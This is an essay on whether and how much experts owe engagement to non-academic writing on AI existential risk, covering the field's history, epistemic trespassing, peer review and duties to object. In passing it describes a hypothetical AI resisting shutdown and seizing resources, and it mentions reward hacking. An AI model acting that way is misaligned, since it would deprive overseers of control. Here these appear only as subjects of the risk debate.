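# Should experts engage with non-academic writing on existential risk from AI, and how much?

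## Experts, outside writers and the shortage of attention

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People without university posts, some without degrees, wrote much of the early literature on it, and much current writing still appears outside scholarly journals. The people best placed to check that writing have other work to do. Suppose a stranger emails a machine-learning researcher a 40-page proposal for making advanced AI safe. She can ignore it, answer in a paragraph, or spend several days on it.

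Ignoring a text means sending no reply and reading only enough to decide that, perhaps the title and abstract. Answering briefly means reading only enough to make one useful comment, such as which step fails or which existing paper covers the same material. Engaging in depth means reading the whole text, checking its argument or experiments, and continuing the discussion when the author replies. The researcher has to choose among these before she knows what the text is worth, and finding that out is most of the work.

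The proposal in her inbox concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) summarize the classic argument for worrying about alignment. It holds that AI progress will come in a sudden jump and produce a system that pursues goals and can overpower everyone else. Almost any goal the system might have would lead to disaster, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly every goal (this is called instrumental convergence). Building the system would therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers took great care. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine given the task of making paperclips turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries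 to stop it. Later writers attacked each premise. Burden and colleagues conclude that the argument doesn't need the sudden jump and that the other premises remain at least plausible.

### How the subject grew up outside universities

Academics were the first to speculate about existential risk from AI. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the result might be human extinction. Sustained work on the problem began outside academia. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attended neither high school nor university, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal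 was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such a system would be a problem in its own right, and the institute changed direction. In 2006 he began writing blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which led to LessWrong, the open web forum where much writing on AI risk still appears.

Bostrom came to the same ideas through a mailing list. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of him, describes how in 1996, as a graduate student, he joined an online discussion group of "Extropians", libertarian enthusiasts for radical technology. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Khatchadourian credits the book with applying the standards of analytic philosophy to ideas that had formed at the edge of academic thought, rather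 than with deep originality.

Computer scientists took longer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, discussed the subject with the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), the concern had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community "usually lacking strong technical credentials". Russell also gave other reasons for his colleagues' reluctance. Attention to long-term risk took time away from current projects, some researchers heard the claims as an attack on their field, and there was no obvious way to study the questions rigorously. In 2016, according to Time's *Stuart Russell*, he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on them. The same year, a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which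 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats as the step from philosophy to a technical agenda. The 2016 paper listed five problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.

Suspicion lasted well past that point. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off AI safety as "very fringe". Part of this suspicion comes from institutional memory. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces the aversion to speculation back to the "AI winters", when AI had a bad name for promising too much. The same researcher thinks academics are still a bit more cautious than others, but that the discussion no longer needs much speculation because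 so many capabilities now exist.

By then the outside writers had built their own venues. In October 2018 the LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a members-only offshoot for alignment research. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented it partly as a way to get newcomers started. The founders intended it as an alternative to academic publishing. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference. A separate research community grew up around such venues, with its own training programmes and funders.

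### Four kinds of text under one label

"Non-academic writing" means work published without scholarly peer review, whoever wrote it. These texts have very little in common, so an expert who applies one policy to all of them will probably misjudge most of them.

Yudkowsky's writings are the obvious example of influential books and essays by people without degrees, and the best known is his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Experts have reason to read these works mostly because other people have. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with drawing them into the field. MIRI now uses the same arguments to campaign for a halt to AI development. An expert who expects to learn nothing from such a book can still do a lot of good by checking it, since a single public review can serve every reader who lacks the background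 to check it themselves.

When trained researchers publish on forums, only the venue is non-academic. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends introductory series by researchers such as Rohin Shah of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI. Full membership of the forum, held by about 50 to 100 people in 2021, is harder to get than a job in the field, because several existing members have to be excited about a candidate's work. Scholars already use this material. Two of the four scenarios of alignment failure in an academic chapter by Burden and colleagues come from Christiano's forum post "What failure looks like". Such a post may be right and relevant to an expert's own work, which is the same reason to read a colleague's paper.

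Reports from laboratories and nonprofits have the advantage of access. Companies can run experiments on models that nobody else can inspect, and nonprofits can pay someone to work on an unfashionable question for a year. In 2023, the most rigorous evaluation of the risk argument that Burden and colleagues could point to was Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The weakness of company reports is that companies choose what to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read drafts before release, and that their comments mostly concerned how a paper would look. An outside expert can check the reasoning in a published report but not in a study the company held back, so these reports are worth reading for their evidence, with some discount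 for what may be missing.

That leaves amateur proposals, the claimed arguments or solutions, often unsolicited, of people with no research record in the field. These proposals typically have no audience that an expert would need to protect from error, no vetting and no private data. The case for reading one rests on the chance that it contains something useful, plus whatever an expert owes to a person who has asked for help. The experience can be bleak for the author. *Issue with AI alignment* came from someone who believed they had figured out something relevant and wanted criticism, but the post went unpublished and the account was banned. Language models have since made such texts easy to produce, and LessWrong now rejects some automatically.

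The boundaries between these groups move over time. In 2001, Yudkowsky's plans for a "Friendly AI" would reasonably have counted as an amateur proposal. A professor who threw them away would have had a fair point about the documents, since Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky himself considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. But the professor would also have missed the person who did more than almost anyone to start the field. It is hard to know how much weight to give this example, because people remember the outsider who turned out to matter and nobody has counted the manifestos from the same years that had no influence.

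### Who the expert is

A domain expert is someone with recognised training and a research record in a field that a text depends on. A 40-page alignment proposal may rely on machine learning on page 5, decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) on page 12 and moral philosophy on page 30. It therefore has several kinds of domain expert, and possibly no reader is an expert in all three fields.

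In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) defines an expert in a field as someone with enough of the evidence to answer the field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers have this competence in one field and pass judgment in another where they lack it. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. It is easy to trespass when a question is "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from two or more fields.

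Whether advanced AI would end in catastrophe is a highly hybridized question, one that takes expertise in more than one field to answer. One argument for catastrophe rests on the premise that almost any goal would lead a powerful system to seize resources. The philosopher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because designers select for that. A writer can work out from decision theory which goals would be dangerous, but needs to know about machine learning to judge whether training tends to produce those goals or weed them out.

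Both camps trespass. Khatchadourian quotes a leading AI researcher who compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That is a confident answer to a hybridized question, and someone can have a distinguished record in machine learning without having read any of the risk literature. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", lead established researchers to place its writers on "mount stupid", the point where confidence is high and knowledge is low. Transformer, which reports the remark, connects it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize it. Ballantyne uses the same finding to criticize eminent scientists who make claims outside their fields.

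Ballantyne holds that someone who realises she is trespassing should lower her confidence unless she has a good defence, and he examines three. All of them turn up in arguments about AI risk:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* This is the machine-learning researcher who regards the risk literature as science fiction. Ballantyne accepts the defence against astrology, but he thinks that reaching it reasonably usually takes considerable effort, because scholars are quick to dismiss research programmes they don't contribute to.
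- *My own evidence settles the matter.* A risk writer may think that instrumental convergence is decisive however engineers train the system. Ballantyne's reply is to ask why, in that case, informed people are still arguing.
- *My skills carry over.* This one must be tempting on a forum devoted to the art of reasoning. The psychological evidence is discouraging: in one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. Skills do carry some distance between neighbouring fields. When historians and high school students interpreted documents from the American Revolution, historians of other periods did worse than specialists in American history, and the historians as a group beat the students.

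Under the first defence, a busy expert who wanted to dismiss the risk literature with confidence would have to do the reading she was hoping to avoid. But Ballantyne's rule applies to confident judgments, so a researcher who deletes the 40-page proposal without judging it has not trespassed. She trespasses only if she then tells people that it, or the whole genre, is worthless.

Not everyone accepts the framework. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, though a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of when and to whom to defer. Noah Smith raises a more basic objection in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* when he asks who gets to draw the boundaries. His objection has force here. When Russell spoke to GiveWell, the main AI association had convened one panel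 on the risks, which mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be of present concern, and no discipline was studying the questions that outsiders were supposedly trespassing on. So a record in machine learning makes someone an authority on particular claims about how training works, several of which appear in most proposals, but not on the whole question of existential risk.

This suggests that experts can narrow the task. Ballantyne allows them to make conditional claims without trespassing, of the form "if another field shows that X is true, then Y follows." A machine-learning researcher can say that the proposal fails if it needs a network to report its own goals accurately, without judging the moral philosophy. For the full question, Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass alone, but to test their answers on a colleague from the other field. This supports some contact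 between machine-learning researchers and people who know the risk literature, but gives much less support to contact with a stranger who knows neither machine learning nor that literature.

### What peer review adds

In peer review, other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Acceptance means that a few people with relevant training looked at the work, and that an editor or committee found their objections answered or tolerable. It doesn't show that the conclusion is true, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments and can miss errors in a long proof.

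Peer review is under particular strain in AI. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, to the point that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, also complains that review is slow, taking about three months at even the fastest conferences. Academics now post papers online before review, and colleagues have often read the important ones by the time a conference accepts them. Readers can therefore infer less from the fact that a text has not yet been reviewed than they could in medicine or history.

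The Alignment Forum's founders thought they could improve on traditional peer review with immediate publication and ratings from many readers, which the forum describes as a form of "peer review". Some people in the community have doubts. A commenter in *Review AI Alignment posts* questioned whether forum reviews would engage well with details, partly because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge them. *Against EA community received wisdom* defends the traditional system on the grounds that nearly every academic discipline has adopted it and that governments rely on it where they can, because decision-makers cannot evaluate all technical work themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would keep the open sharing of ideas but add formal requirements for verification, so that outsiders can check claims that now spread largely through trust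 and reputation.

Unlike forum ratings, peer review also commits particular people to reading a work. An editor finds reviewers who agree to read the whole manuscript, whereas a forum post gets only the attention its visitors choose to give it, which may be none if the author is unknown. The stranger with the 40-page proposal has no editor to find readers, which is why the proposal went straight to the researcher's inbox.

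## Is there a duty to engage?

The stranger who wrote the 40-page proposal hopes the researcher will read it, and may feel wronged if she doesn't. She might have several different duties, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. The most obvious is a duty to read the proposal. She might also have a duty to answer its author, which a single sentence could satisfy, or a duty to look into the subject of existential risk from AI, using whatever sources she likes. The least demanding possibility is a duty not to publicly dismiss what she hasn't read, which she can meet by saying nothing about it.

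Studying AI risk and answering strangers who write about it are separate activities, and an expert could do either without the other. There is a strong case that every expert has a duty not to dismiss work they haven't read. The profession as a whole has a duty to look into the subject, and so do some of its members individually, mainly those who build advanced AI or make public statements about its dangers. Experts have a duty to read a particular stranger's work or reply to it only in special circumstances.

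### Rescue and the duty to warn

The simplest argument for a duty is that few people can judge the technical side of a proposal like this one, and if its author is right about the danger, everyone's life is at stake. That makes engaging seem like a rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and has to wade in, even though it will ruin an expensive outfit. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so a starving child abroad has just as strong a claim to the price of the outfit. Philosophers usually treat the two cases differently. In the traditional terms Lackey (2018) uses in *The Duty to Object*, saving the child in the pond is a perfect duty, which leaves no choice about what to do. Helping distant children is an imperfect duty, which means people have to do enough of it but can choose when, how and for whom.

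One explanation, which Lackey takes from the philosopher Violette Igneski, is that at the pond a specific person can do a specific thing that ends the danger. Lackey thinks the same contrast exists for knowledge. Suppose a cancer researcher hears a colleague at a conference speak hopefully about a treatment protocol that the researcher herself has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. Normally she can choose where to correct errors about cancer treatment, but here she has to speak up, in what Lackey calls an "epistemic rescue".

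Reading a proposal in the inbox differs from saving the child in the pond. The passer-by can see that the child needs help, whereas the researcher would need days to find out whether the proposal could help anyone. She can't use the stakes to choose which text to read, because nearly everything written about existential risk has the same stakes. If she works on AI safety herself, they are an equally good reason to continue her own research. The next section considers how likely a given text is to matter, but if the chance is small and thousands of other texts share it, reading the text is aid rather than rescue.

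It would be more like a real rescue if a company announced that it would rely on a certain method for monitoring its AI systems, and a researcher had already tested that method and watched it fail. She would have a duty to warn the company, because she would know about a danger that it didn't and could explain it in one email. But people can only warn about what they already know, so this duty doesn't settle whether an expert who knows nothing about AI risk has to learn about it.

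### What scientists owe the rest of us

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) gives a reason why some experts do have to find out. Like everyone else, scientists have a general responsibility not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person creates one unknowingly when they should have known better. For example, someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they do think about it and light the fire anyway.

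Douglas rejects the claim, made by some scientists, that they needn't worry about consequences because knowledge is too valuable to limit the search for it. Douglas argues that nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing, however much scientists might learn, so knowledge doesn't outrank everything else. Scientists are also often the only people who can see what might go wrong. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for example, some people worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and wipe out human life. The physicist Hans Bethe worked on the question and determined that this was impossible. Scientists could leave such thinking to others only by giving outsiders authority over their decisions at every stage of the research, which Douglas expects they would hate.

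A machine-learning researcher who trains increasingly capable systems is roughly in Bethe's position. She has a duty to investigate whether her systems could cause a catastrophe, and she can't claim that nobody could have expected her to think of it, because her field constantly discusses the possibility. The argument is weaker for people further from the work. A statistician who builds no such systems doesn't endanger anyone by staying ignorant. Even the researcher only has to investigate the subject, and she can use whichever sources she finds most useful. Bethe did his own calculation, and he would have met his responsibility just as well without reading any letters about the question.

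Scientists also have responsibilities that come with the role, and one of these is closer to a duty to read. Douglas writes that "Simply ignoring other people's works or arguments is not acceptable in science." In context, she means that scientists can't go on ignoring evidence against their own views, and must find fault with it, accommodate it or call for further investigation. This doesn't oblige them to read everything. But an expert who has published the claim that training weeds out dangerous goals owes some response to a good counterargument, and it shouldn't matter much whether the counterargument appears in a journal or on LessWrong. The expert owes this response because she made the claim, so this duty doesn't apply if the stranger's proposal concerns something she has never written about. Scientists also accept a duty to review manuscripts, but in that case an editor asks them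 to, and the editor has some reason to think that the manuscript is worth the reviewer's time.

Another argument appeals to who pays. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities tie their freedom to do research to an expectation that they benefit humanity. Volacu, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*, applies similar reasoning to a field that most people wouldn't associate with AI. Political philosophers know about designing institutions, the public often funds them, and secure jobs let them speak independently of governments and companies. Volacu thinks that they should therefore engage with AI, including the existential risk, in public as well as in scholarship. (The essay opens with a blog post, in which Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years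 of building powerful AI at 20%.)

The funding argument seems to be a good reason for universities to study existential risk from AI but a weak reason for academics to engage with any particular text. Taxpayers fund a university so that somebody there works on important problems, which doesn't entitle each taxpayer to a professor's time. The argument also doesn't cover the many people who know most about advanced AI but work for private companies. The argument from negligence applies fully to them.

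### When a risk is too small to bother with

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It ended by calling stories about existential risk fearmongering. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected, citing a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets predicted that rubber seals could fail in the cold and argued for hours against launching. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, the company's managers overruled them, and the seven people aboard died.

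Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude yardstick for the risk of a catastrophe from AI. They treat that rate as an upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is half a million times higher. The comparison is loose, because one figure is per flight and the other covers decades, but an expert who thought Carlsmith was a thousand times too pessimistic would still put the risk well above the limit. The impression that "this sounds like science fiction" isn't enough to justify an estimate as low as one in 10 million. Price and Connelly say that Nature's editors couldn't have had the expertise to rule the risk out, and that even scientific institutions that have had far more discussion haven't met that standard.

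This is a very good argument against dismissing the subject unread, and a good argument that somebody has to study it. But it is a poor argument for reading any particular text, because the rule is about ignoring a risk. Leaving one proposal out of thousands unread raises the risk only if it contains something necessary that nobody else will come up with. If the rule did apply to texts, any author could oblige experts to read their work by predicting the end of the world. Price and Connelly partly prevent this with a second rule, which is to listen to experts insofar as one can tell who they are. They stress that the people worried about AI include leading scientists and are "not fringe figures". In 2001 this rule would have given nobody a reason to read Yudkowsky, which is some evidence that it excludes too much.

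The duty not to dismiss unread work also takes no time to fulfil, so being busy is no excuse. If a journalist asks a professor whether people should worry about AI, "I haven't looked into it" is a perfectly respectable answer. Experts can judge a whole genre from a sample, as long as they are candid about the sample. An expert who has read ten such pieces and found none of them useful can say so, but if she says "These are all written by cranks", she is making a claim about many authors she knows nothing about.

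### Correcting errors and being fair to speakers

Lackey's main subject is a duty to object to false or unwarranted claims. If someone at a departmental gathering repeats a rumour that a colleague plagiarised part of his book, anyone present who knows it's only a rumour should say so, even if the others won't listen. Unlike, say, the duty to keep a promise, this duty shrinks when other people have already objected and grows with a person's authority, so a paediatrician has more of a duty than a bus driver to speak up about the safety of vaccines.

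The duty to object has limits, since objecting to every falsehood would take up nearly all of everyone's waking hours. Lackey also points out that one person can make only so many effective objections. A colleague who raises 35 objections gets a reputation as a complainer, but each objection would get a hearing if it came from a different person. If an expert responded to every bad alignment proposal on the internet, people would presumably stop reading her responses.

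The duty to object starts when an expert comes across a claim she knows is false, so she doesn't have to look for claims to refute. This makes the duty strongest for influential books and essays and weak for the stranger's proposal, which has no audience to protect. But Lackey thinks we owe even a single colleague a correction about a faulty data set, with nothing practical at stake, if it takes very little effort. By the same reasoning, a researcher who glances at the proposal and immediately sees a fatal error should probably tell the author, though she doesn't have to spend three days looking for one.

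Answering some claims and not others can also do harm. Lackey imagines two innocent murder suspects and a witness who saw the real killer. If the witness clears only the first suspect, the police may conclude that the second is guilty. An expert who publicly refutes one alignment proposal might likewise seem to endorse the others. I doubt this happens much with unsolicited texts, because nobody assumes the expert has read them all. The risk is greater for a regular critic of the field, whose silence readers may take as approval.

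The argument from fairness concerns how much credibility experts give people. Fricker (2007) calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony a white jury refuses to believe. People who write amateur proposals sometimes make a similar complaint, that experts ignore them because they have no degree.

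A research record is some evidence of whether a technical argument will hold up, whereas Robinson's race had no bearing on whether he was telling the truth. Giving less initial credence to a stranger with no record is therefore not unjust in itself. It becomes unjust when the expert discounts the argument more than the evidence warrants, keeps discounting it after the text has shown that its author knows the field, or is really reacting to a foreign name rather than to the missing record. Wanderer (2012), in *Addressing testimonial injustice*, distinguishes the injustice of ignoring a speaker from that of rejecting what the speaker says, which fits the difference between leaving a text unread and publicly dismissing it. An expert who reads no unsolicited proposals may be unhelpful, but she isn't treating one author worse than another. To be fair, she should apply the same quick check to everyone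 if she applies one at all, and she has strong reason not to dismiss a group of authors because of who they are.

### Reasons to say no

An author can have a claim on a particular expert's time. She may have agreed to comment, invited submissions, or criticised the author by name, or she may be the author's supervisor. A reply from someone else wouldn't discharge her duty, just as a promise to visit a friend in hospital isn't kept if someone else goes. A stranger doesn't get such a claim by sending her a piece of writing. If that were enough, everyone who sent her one would have the same claim, and she couldn't satisfy them all.

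Lackey uses guilt to tell the two kinds of duty apart. People feel guilty and apologise when they break a promise, even with an excellent excuse, but nobody feels guilty about failing to correct false statements they overheard on the train. Most experts probably don't feel guilty about unread emails either. A lack of guilt isn't very strong evidence, though, because most people also don't feel guilty about distant starving children, and Singer would say that they should.

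The researcher does have duties to other people. She has to supervise her doctoral students, she has agreed to review papers, and a grant may be paying her to finish a particular project. An afternoon spent on the proposal is time taken from one of these. But these duties don't remove the duty to look into the subject. Being busy doesn't excuse someone who trains advanced AI from considering whether it's dangerous, just as it doesn't excuse a driver from looking at the road.

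Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, defends a more surprising reason for refusal. Being open-minded towards an argument, for Fantl, means being willing to lower one's confidence if, after time spent on the argument, every step seems compelling and no flaw turns up. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that this is sometimes a mistake:

1. People can know that something is true even when they can't fault an argument against it. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves are hard to refute, and everybody still knows that things move.
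2. People who know something should act on it.
3. If someone knows that an argument leads to a false conclusion, the thing to do is not to let it change their mind.

Pretending to be open-minded doesn't help, because it is manipulative, and admitting to a closed mind tends to make the conversation useless. So Fantl concludes that in many cases the right thing is not to engage at all. People who write proposals often complain that nobody has refuted them. Fantl answers that the absence of a refutation isn't enough, and that they have to show that the expert doesn't know what she thinks she knows.

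Fantl's argument works well for some proposals. Suppose the author claims to have written a program that can decide whether any given program will ever do something harmful. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, rules that out, so the researcher knows there's a mistake somewhere in the 40 pages and has no duty to find it. But the argument only covers what she knows, and she doesn't know that advanced AI is safe. Fantl accepts that expert testimony can destroy knowledge, and many experts dispute that advanced AI is safe. His argument can therefore excuse an expert from reading or answering a text, but she still has a duty to look into the subject.

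The argument also gives experts less license than amateurs to dismiss what they can't refute. An amateur should expect to meet clever arguments that they can't fault, so meeting one is little evidence that it's right. An expert who can't find the flaw should be surprised and take the argument more seriously. A machine learning researcher who reads a proposal covering several fields is an expert on the pages about machine learning and an amateur on the pages about decision theory. On Fantl's view, she may dismiss an argument about decision theory that would worry a decision theorist.

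The review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises this part of the theory. According to the review, an amateur is entitled to shrug off an argument because they reasonably believe that the real experts have found the flaw. Suppose an amateur and an expert both know something, and then both meet an argument against it that seems flawless. On Fantl's theory, the expert loses her knowledge while the amateur, who has watched this happen, keeps theirs, which can't be right. The review also worries about "ostrich epistemology", in which people acquire knowledge and then hide from anything that might disturb it. Fantl allows that an amateur who learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw may lose knowledge too. I think this concedes most of what matters here. The researcher can shrug off page 12 if she has some reason to think that decision theorists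 would, and otherwise she should say that she can't judge it.

I think Fantl's warnings about closed-minded engagement matter less for proposals. McCormick argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people can fruitfully engage with claims they know to be false, without deceiving anyone. Fantl agrees that this is easier when the other person has come for advice, and an author who asks where a proposal goes wrong is asking for advice. An expert who replies that step four contradicts Rice's theorem is helping that author, not manipulating them.

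Neil Levy objects to engaging in public. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, starts from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how a belief came about. If two friends split a restaurant bill and get different answers, the disagreement gives each a reason to doubt their own arithmetic. An invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence, because it suggests that the speaker is competent and worth hearing. Even if someone in the audience refutes what the speaker said, the invitation still counts as evidence. Levy adds that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists partly so they could say afterwards that the debates took place.

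Reading a proposal in private produces no such evidence, a private reply produces a little because the author can mention it to others, and a public debate produces a lot. An unknown author gains a great deal from a public exchange with a well-known professor, but a bestselling author already has an audience and gains little from a hostile review. One reader pointed out that speakers can also use a refusal as proof that they are being silenced. Levy agreed that the risk was real and that it is partly an empirical question which effect is bigger.

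Levy's argument also assumes that we have good reason to think the speaker is wrong. We do for creationism and for the author who claims to have disproved Rice's theorem, but the assumption fits existential risk from AI poorly, because the experts themselves disagree. *Not up for debate* (2026) complicates this distinction by describing some reasons to refuse a platform on unsettled questions and some to grant one on settled questions.

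### A duty that the profession shares

These arguments mostly support an imperfect duty, meaning that experts should do a reasonable amount of engaging but can each choose the texts. There is a similar dispute in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Mark Nelson argued that nobody ever has a positive duty to believe something, because our evidence supports endlessly many beliefs and we can't be obliged to form them all. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, replies that this only rules out a duty to form any *particular* belief. Similarly, experts can't have a duty to read every text about AI risk, because the supply is endless, but they can still have a duty to read some.

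The duty may also belong first to the profession and only then to its members. Suppose three people at a meeting hear a colleague say, wrongly, that the dean is resigning. Somebody ought to correct this, and once one of them has, none of them has any further duty to do so. Lackey concludes that the duty to object belongs to the group. Each member's share depends on what they can contribute, such as expertise and credibility, and on how much the others are doing. Philosophers of science have reached similar views about research. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that responsibilities that conflict for an individual scientist can be reconciled at the level of the community. Douglas (2018), in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, holds that the minimum standards for the scientific community are more demanding than those for each scientist. Volacu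 also suggests that political philosophers' duty to engage with AI may be collective.

I find this the most convincing account of the duty to look into the subject. It would be a serious failure if no one in machine learning had examined the arguments for catastrophe, but a particular specialist in medical imaging who hasn't examined them has not failed. The account also explains why each person's share of the duty changes over time. When Russell spoke to GiveWell in 2014, very few established computer scientists had studied the question, so each one who could study it had a larger share than a similar person has today.

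The obvious weakness is that everyone may leave it to someone else. One response is to fix each person's share at what it would be if everybody did their part, as the philosopher Liam Murphy proposes for charity. Lackey rejects this with another pond example. Two children are drowning and two adults are on the bank. One adult rescues a child while the other just watches. Surely having done a fair share doesn't permit the rescuer to let the second child drown. So those who are willing have to do more when others do less.

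That is a fair answer for ponds and department meetings, where everybody can see who is doing what, but experts read in private. If the author sends the proposal to 40 professors, each can assume that one of the other 39 will deal with it, and none will learn that nobody did. The collective duty therefore works tolerably well for public claims, where an expert can check whether a competent rebuttal exists, but badly for unsolicited texts. It would work better if readers left a visible record or if someone assigned the texts, which depends partly on institutions and their funding.

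Lackey's account also has an awkward consequence. People who always object acquire a further duty, because others start to draw conclusions from their silence. A professor known for answering strangers would then owe more answers than a colleague who never replied to anyone, and would probably receive more proposals too. An expert who foresaw this would have a reason never to start answering. Lackey hopes that the duty won't demand too much, since most communities have plenty of people willing to object, but they have too few who are willing to read 40 pages carefully.

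### What experts say about their own obligations

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, has been unusually explicit about feeling a duty to engage. He made the 2015 comparison with overpopulation on Mars, as the Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, among others. A week later Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, wrote that he still didn't understand how AI could cause extinction, but that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and to make sure he understood the risk. He planned to talk to people with thoughtful views, asked readers to suggest some, and promised to report back.

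Ng accepted a duty to look into the subject, in particular because he had high regard for some of the people who were worried. This is Price and Connelly's rule about listening to experts. He invited suggestions but didn't commit to reading anything strangers sent him. One forum commenter noticed the collective problem in reverse, since plenty of people could explain the risk to Ng and it would be a mess if all of them tried.

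Ng did have the conversation with Hinton, but according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, the two still disagreed about pausing the development of more advanced systems. By the end of October, SiliconANGLE (2023) had quoted Ng as saying that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton, who had left Google that spring to warn about the dangers of AI, replied publicly.

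I don't think this proves that Ng's open mind was only for show, though some people will read it that way. Someone can fulfil a duty to understand an argument without accepting it, and Ng went further than most sceptics by seeking out an opponent and talking with him in public. The later remark is less impressive. It may be a good reason to distrust warnings from companies that stand to gain from regulation, but it has no bearing on whether the argument for the risk is sound, which is what he had set out to understand.

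Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, took the opposite view the same year, during a dispute over whether existential risk was distracting people from the harms that AI already causes. He compared the dispute to geothermal engineers being angry at scientists who work on carbon capture, and wrote that "you don't have a positive duty to consider and talk about everything." This is surely right for individuals, and it's compatible with a collective duty, since a profession that divides up the work needs specialists who stick to their own part. But specialising only excuses silence, so a geothermal engineer who announces that carbon capture is nonsense needs to have looked into it.

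The philosopher David Thorstad engages more than either of them and hardly mentions duty. He writes a blog for and about effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes existential risk very seriously. He thinks many of the movement's claims about risk are exaggerated. He says he shares many of its values, thinks it important to get better at doing good, and hopes some of his posts will help people do so. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) describes his aim as using academic research to drive positive change in and around the movement. He considers much of his academic work significantly better than his blogging, and uses the blog partly to make his papers accessible. Two of the papers are about AI. One disputes the claim that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, and the other disputes mathematical theorems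 that are supposed to show that AI systems will seek power.

Thorstad uses the latitude that an imperfect duty would give him. When he started a new job, he cut the blog from weekly to fortnightly posts because he no longer trusted himself to keep up the quality. He also says that his papers already cover most of the topics in AI risk that he is comfortable speculating about. In a comment on his update, an admiring reader complained that the movement's main organisations had "briefly acknowledged, then simply ignored" his papers. If so, it was the organisations that failed to engage. Douglas's norm that people should respond to valid criticism of their published claims was written for scientists, but it applies just as much to nonprofits that publish estimates of existential risk.

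## What an hour of expert reading is worth

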